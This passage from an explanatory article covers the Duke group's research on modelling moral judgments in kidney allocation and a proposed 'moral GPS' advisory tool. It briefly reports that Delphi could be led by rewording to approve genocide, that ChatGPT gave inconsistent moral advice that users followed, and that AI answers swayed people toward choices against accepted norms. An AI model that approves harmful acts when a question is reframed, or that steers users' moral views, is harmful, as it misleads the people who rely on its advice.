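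When almost everyone agreed about a case, each person gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. In the cases that divided people, they gave a different answer from their usual one about 10 to 15% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 people never did. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because in the divisive cases of the second survey people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. People were least consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

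The team then fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, and models of two different people on about 74%. Surprisingly, people resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled strangers, but some of the disagreement comes from the method. An artificial decision-maker who always followed the same strict rules reached only 88%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. So more than half of the apparent change between a person's sessions would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

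The larger follow-up is *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Patients now had eight features, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session.

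*Response stability* is how often a person gives the same answer when the same case comes up again. The team measured it as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose most often. On average, people departed from that choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when the features split evenly.

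These figures are higher than they sound. Over three sessions, with six showings of each case, someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their usual choice about 34% of the time. The rate is below 50% because whichever patient they picked more often counts as the usual choice. In the hardest cases, people departed from their usual choice more than half as often as a coin-flipper would.

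*Model stability* is how much models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions agree. Keswani and colleagues compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Participants were usually steady on both measures or unsteady on both. When the team split them at the median of each measure, 147 people were steady on both and 153 unsteady on both, with about 50 in each of the mixed groups.

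Unsteady people's judgments were harder to predict. A neural network fitted to each person separately had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. For one language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was only 5 points, but that model made more errors in every group. Predictions for the least steady people also tended to get worse as they answered more questions after training.

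Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no fixed model can be right both times about someone who gives two different answers to the same case. The grouping also creates part of the gap, because when a person's choices are hard to fit, the models from different sessions tend to disagree, which puts that person in an unsteady group. The 16 points therefore show how much accuracy a designer can expect to lose with such people, but not that a better model could recover it.

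### Which answer to follow

Suppose someone chooses on Monday to give the kidney to a parent of two rather than to a patient who has waited longer, then makes the opposite choice between the same patients on Friday. An AI meant to act on this person's values could follow the earlier judgment, the later one, some average of the two, or neither. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why the answer changed. The later answer should count if the person reconsidered and changed their mind, but not if they were tired or distracted.

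People with high response stability relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one they cared about most. They may have been saving effort, since each session took about 22 minutes and consisted mostly of near-identical questions. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them and stopped attending to the rest. Either would lead to the same answers, so the choices alone can't show which happened. Consistency in later sessions wouldn't show it either, because someone who saves effort out of boredom in the fourth session will probably keep doing so in the fifth.

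People who were unsteady on both measures kept using many features and changing how much each one counted. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case it would make sense to keep asking them. Or they may have been weighing each case afresh, which some would think proper when a life is at stake. This group answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed the same, so they may have thought less carefully.

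A designer can give recent answers more weight if a person has changed their mind, or use a method that treats inconsistent answers as noise if the person was tired. But giving more weight to a tired person's recent answers would build fatigue into the model, and treating a change of mind as noise would erase it. Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, and suggest showing some participants where they have contradicted themselves.

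The reasons people give for their judgments also need checking. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those whose choices were most consistent tended to report being influenced by more features than their choices reflected. The hybrid approach could therefore start with more features than people will ever act on.

Sometimes a person has no real preference between the two patients, so neither answer deserves special weight, and a change between Monday and Friday isn't a sign of confusion. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients care which of them is chosen, and a designer still has to notice the tie and decide how to break it.

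Active learning, which many researchers use to save time, doesn't solve the problem. In this method, software picks each new question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which it worked no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when either preferences changed drastically and patients had many features, or the model was of the wrong type. The most informative questions also tend to be close calls, which people answer least consistently.

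If a hospital based its policy on many people's pooled answers, some of the wavering would cancel out, but pooling helps less with close cases. In one comparison that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, 53% of all answers favored the first patient, while individuals departed from their own usual choice about 14% of the time. Pooling doesn't help a tool meant to represent one person.

All of these participants were laypeople deciding about invented patients, and surgeons might be steadier, or waver over different cases. Most people who began the larger study didn't complete enough sessions to count, and they may have differed from those who did. The study also covered only days. Over years, people have children, fall ill or watch a relative go through dialysis, and there is much better reason to replace an old judgment with a new one after such an experience than after a change of mind within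 a few days.

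## From predicting judgments to giving moral advice

Hospitals could use models of people's moral judgments to set policy, but Schaich Borg also wants individuals to get advice from models of their own judgments. In her talk at the US National Academies, she called this tool a "moral GPS" and said it was still in development. It would compare a decision someone is about to make with a model of what that person thinks when calm and rested.

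### How a moral GPS would work

The user trains the tool in advance, with time to think. They make pairwise comparisons, software fits an interpretable model to their answers, and they read and correct the model. For example, someone might find that the model counts obesity against a patient, decide that this is unfair, and remove that factor. When a real decision comes up, the tool flags a choice that fits badly with the corrected model. The group has started with kidney patients, and Schaich Borg wants to move on to other scarce medical resources, job applications and promotions.

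Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, give an example of someone who might want this help. A transplant surgeon told them about being called at 3 a.m. after a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

Suppose he had trained a moral GPS on several hundred choices, and his model gave a lot of weight to time on the waiting list. He now leans toward patient A, whom he saw last week. The tool recommends patient B, who is similar but has waited four years longer. He may realize he forgot about the wait. Or he may stay with A because he knows something the model leaves out, such as an infection B has just caught. If the tool had also picked A, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think he could be more confident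 in his choice.

Suppose the model and the tired surgeon each match the surgeon's considered judgment 90% of the time. That is about the accuracy the two-stage models reached on survey answers. If their mistakes are independent, the model and the tired surgeon agree in 82 cases out of 100, and both are right in 81 of those. In the other 18 cases, the two are equally likely to be right. So agreement is reassuring, but a flagged disagreement is only a reason to think again. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster in the same hard cases, which makes agreement less reassuring.

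Schaich Borg's larger claim is that people and AI can improve each other's moral judgment. People correct the model and learn about their own views from it. The group has done much more work on correcting the model than on helping people learn from it. "We're not advocating that AI replace human decision-making," Schaich Borg said in *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, an article in The Outline about the kidney algorithm. She added that AI can bring people's biases into the open, where they can discuss them.

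### What the person would think if better informed

If people train the tool when they are calm, that deals with tiredness and haste, but they can still be wrong about the facts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want a model that predicts *idealized judgment*, the judgment a person would make if they were informed, calm and free of biases they reject. The idea comes from the ideal observer tradition in philosophy, which bases moral judgments on what a fully informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also cite US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1976 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

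They propose a different correction for each source of error. For ignorance, they suggest a test much like the one in *Moral AI*, but with groups who get different amounts of information, so that researchers can predict what the less informed would have said if they had known more. Such predictions are easier to make for a population than for one person. If the information changes the minds of a fifth of participants, a designer still has to guess whether a particular surgeon would be among them.

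To detect confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, overload may be the reason. But they admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to context.

Leaving race out of the descriptions is not enough to prevent bias, because other facts, such as a postal code, can stand in for race. Researchers would also check whether the model gives Black and white patients who are otherwise alike the same chance of a kidney, which requires data on race. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a computer can't be biased about race if nobody enters that information. The more careful position in the paper with Skorburg is right.

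Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these corrections. Advice based on the corrections also depends on three assumptions: that designers can identify people's errors without choosing a moral theory, that the corrected judgment deserves some authority, and that users will treat the output as advice.

### Finding errors without a moral theory

The list of errors looks neutral. People on all sides accuse their opponents of ignorance, confusion and bias, so correcting these faults seems to hold people only to their own standards. Correcting ignorance does this well, because most people who learn they had the facts wrong will want to decide again.

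Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count excessive emotion as a distortion, but emotion is a harder case because someone has to decide how much is excessive. A surgeon's sympathy for a patient with small children could be a lapse, or it could help him notice something important. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Schaich Borg declined to rank reasoned judgments above emotional ones. She noted that some researchers trust only reasoned judgments, while others think a good person should also have the right feelings.

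The definition of bias also misses some prejudices. If a bias is an influence that the person rejects, then a manager who sincerely believes that men deserve promotion ahead of women has no bias to correct, and the tool would recommend men. When the interviewer raised this problem, Schaich Borg replied that the tool should also show users how their choices compare with those of their local group, their profession or the wider population. That would expose an unusual prejudice, but it would reassure a manager whose colleagues share the prejudice.

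Even a well-meaning manager must decide what counts as fair before the tool can flag an unfair choice. So although designers can avoid committing to a complete moral theory, they and their users still have to make some moral decisions that surveys won't settle.

### Why the corrected judgment should count

People often wish they had followed their calmer judgment, and advice based on their own standards is harder to dismiss than a stranger's. But the calmer judgments here were about invented patients, with nothing at stake. They may also be out of date, or may have varied between sessions, as many people's did in the stability studies.

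A more basic objection is that even calm, well-informed people may be wrong about what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong himself says that a century ago, people in some places wrongly thought it acceptable for a husband to rape his wife. He accepts that a moral machine built then would have differed from one built today, and that today's will also contain mistakes. He proposes using the best views available and admitting that some of them may be wrong.

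With Skorburg, he adds that idealized judgments are evidence about what is right, which can be useful without being conclusive, but they don't make an act right. This is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that informed and calm people tend to get moral questions right. More facts and rest might have changed few husbands' minds a century ago, because they didn't regard favoring themselves as a fault. When a model trained on someone's answers gives the same answer as that person, the match helps rule out a slip but does little to rule out a settled error that both share.

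Schaich Borg gave a somewhat different answer, telling the interviewer that the public's wish to consider age or drinking in kidney exchange was, for the group, "an empirical question" and not a normative one. A survey can establish what people want, but building their wishes into an algorithm is a normative step that needs a reason. Besides the point about public funding, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that people may stop supporting a hospital that ignores their values.

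The two colleagues may also differ about what morality is. Sinnott-Armstrong believes that a single morality applies to all humans, whether or not they recognize it. Schaich Borg calls morality "a very personal thing" and doubts that it has a universal definition, though she thinks some ideas, such as the wrongness of unjust harm, persist through history. A tool that describes a user's own values fits her view more easily than his.

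### Whether users would treat it as advice

Schaich Borg worries about users who ignore the tool and users who rely on it too much. Someone with a strong conviction may be unable to take in the message that this conviction conflicts with their own values. Users who always follow the tool may lose practice in moral thinking and miss its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider the danger of overreliance overblown.

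Two sets of experiments bear on these worries. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked 296 people whether humans or computers should make decisions in 18 situations, from sentencing criminals to choosing advertisements. No personality measure consistently predicted the answers. People favored computers more if they thought computers were good at complicated tasks and if they had already heard of computers making that kind of decision. Whether a human could override the computer made no significant difference.

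The team then had 177 people read a short article about kidney exchange, and their views moved about half a point toward computers on a five-point scale. In a further experiment with 154 people, some imagined hearing from a trusted authority that exchanges already used computers, and their views moved 0.78 points toward computers. Others imagined hearing both this and that nobody yet had enough data on whether computers did better, and their views moved 0.29 points toward humans.

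These questions were about computers that decide, and people may feel differently about a tool that advises. Still, the results suggest that a hospital could win acceptance for a moral GPS just by using it, before anyone has shown that it works. They also suggest that the promise of a human override, however important, does little to change people's preferences.

Chan, Doyle and colleagues, including Schaich Borg, tested how people respond to feedback about their own values in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The team randomly assigned each participant a statement about their values and attributed it to an AI model, though no AI was involved. Some participants, for example, read that they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about how many dependents the patients had. Participants then made 20 choices between a patient who would live longer and one with more dependents.

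The table shows how often, on average, they chose the patient who would live longer. The first of these two experiments had 322 participants, and the second had 369.

| Feedback before choosing | 322 people | 369 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| "AI": you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| "AI": you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
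| "Expert psychologists": you care more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

The evidence that feedback from "AI" changed people's choices is weak. The rise from 45% to 56% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the rise from 40% to 45% clearly missed it (p = 0.15). The jump to 60% after feedback from "expert psychologists" was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Statements about dependents from either source had no clear effect.

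Even a modest effect would be a problem for a tool meant to reflect the user's own values, because the output could change the values the tool measures. Suppose the model wrongly ranks life expectancy as a surgeon's top priority. The surgeon reads this, believes it and begins to choose accordingly. If the software then learns from these choices, the model will look more accurate than it was. Designers could guard against this by testing the model on choices the surgeon made before seeing any feedback. They should also be careful about presenting the tool as the work of psychologists.

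An earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues gives some reason to hope that a moral GPS would influence people less than a random statement does. In it, 91 people made ten choices before they received the false feedback, which had no detectable effect on their next ten. They may already have formed their own rule, as someone who had trained a moral GPS would have. But that experiment was smaller and used simpler choices.

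Newer AI may be more persuasive. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 people faced moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted accepted moral norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. An interpretable moral GPS would also give reasons, which could help careful users spot its mistakes but could also persuade hurried users to accept them. People also tend to underestimate how much AI advice affects them, according to *Pandora's Bots?* (2025), IEAI's report on a talk by the psychologist Eyal Aharoni.

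Persuading people is also not enough to change what they do. Schaich Borg said in an interview that the psychopaths she studied could nearly always name the right action but "never did it." She therefore cares more about behavior than judgment, and thinks empathy predicts behavior better than stated principles do. Users who are not psychopaths, such as a surgeon or manager, could also agree with the tool and still act otherwise.

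### Asking a language model instead

People can already ask a chatbot for moral advice on any subject, without answering hundreds of questions first. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, was an early attempt at a general moral adviser. Its developers took the bottom-up approach, training a language model on people's moral judgments. Users could type in a situation and get a verdict. Schaich Borg notes in her National Academies slides that human raters found Delphi's answers acceptable 92% of the time.

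The public soon found some of Delphi's bad answers. The philosopher Colin Allen told the Carnegie Council that Delphi called it wrong to mash potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, but that users could get it to approve of genocide if the description mentioned saving enough lives. The developers added disclaimers within weeks. The 92% is an average over the questions that the raters saw, so it is a poor guide to how Delphi responds when a user keeps rewording a question until the answer is yes. Allen also complained that the developers had never considered a hybrid approach. He and Wendell Wallach had recommended one in their 2009 book, from which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg took their division into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

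Chatbots later became far more capable, but early ones gave inconsistent moral advice. A researcher told the University of Southern Denmark that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes argued against it, and that users' judgments tended to follow its advice.

Dickerson and colleagues compared language models with people in more detail in a 2026 version of their kidney study. When people chose between patients in 14 comparisons, about 17% of their answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the language models. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could. In several comparisons that divide people, most of the models favored the patient most people did not. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and less to time on the waiting list.

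The team then trained four smaller language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as that of a simple decision tree (78%), which a person can read. The model also learned to express indecision, but mostly in the wrong cases. In a separate test, language models given a few examples of one person's choices failed to recover that person's preferences.

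These language models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may predict people's judgments better. But a moral GPS is meant to tell a user what follows from their own values, and even a chatbot that matched the majority's judgments perfectly would not do that. For that purpose, the study gives no reason to abandon a model that the user can inspect and correct. A chatbot can advise on more decisions, though, because a moral GPS can advise only on those for which someone has worked out the relevant features.

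Schaich Borg's published remarks about language models are mostly about how talking to them affects people, rather than about moral advice. She told herCAREER that people spend hours with chatbots instead of with each other, and she fears "a famine of social interaction". She also sees benefits: some autistic people may feel better heard by AI, and people with post-traumatic stress disorder may find it easier to confide in something that doesn't judge them. In the Behavioral Design Podcast episode *Building Moral AI with Jana Schaich Borg*, she discussed why current models fall short, and the hosts present the group's hybrid approach in their notes as a possible improvement.

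### Funding and results so far

The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* lists a grant of $205,147 for a project that Schaich Borg directed from July 2018 to August 2020. The project's aims included measuring how ignorance, bias and fatigue affect moral judgment and finding ways to make decision-makers more receptive to guidance.

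OpenAI later funded a project called "Making Moral AI". AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024) reports that the $1 million grant went to a team led by Sinnott-Armstrong, with Schaich Borg as co-investigator. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* describes it as a three-year grant ending in 2025, but Duke University's *Making Moral AI* gives the dates as July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026. heise online also repeats a report that Sinnott-Armstrong said he was not allowed to talk about the work. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge the project, whose funder sells a competing source of moral advice, ChatGPT.

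The group tested an early version of the idea at a computer science conference, using an algorithm to predict visitors' moral choices from their earlier ones. Sinnott-Armstrong said it worked "better than chance but not as well as we would have hoped." No working moral GPS or final report on the OpenAI project appears to be public, although the grant may have supported some of the kidney studies the group published during the grant period.
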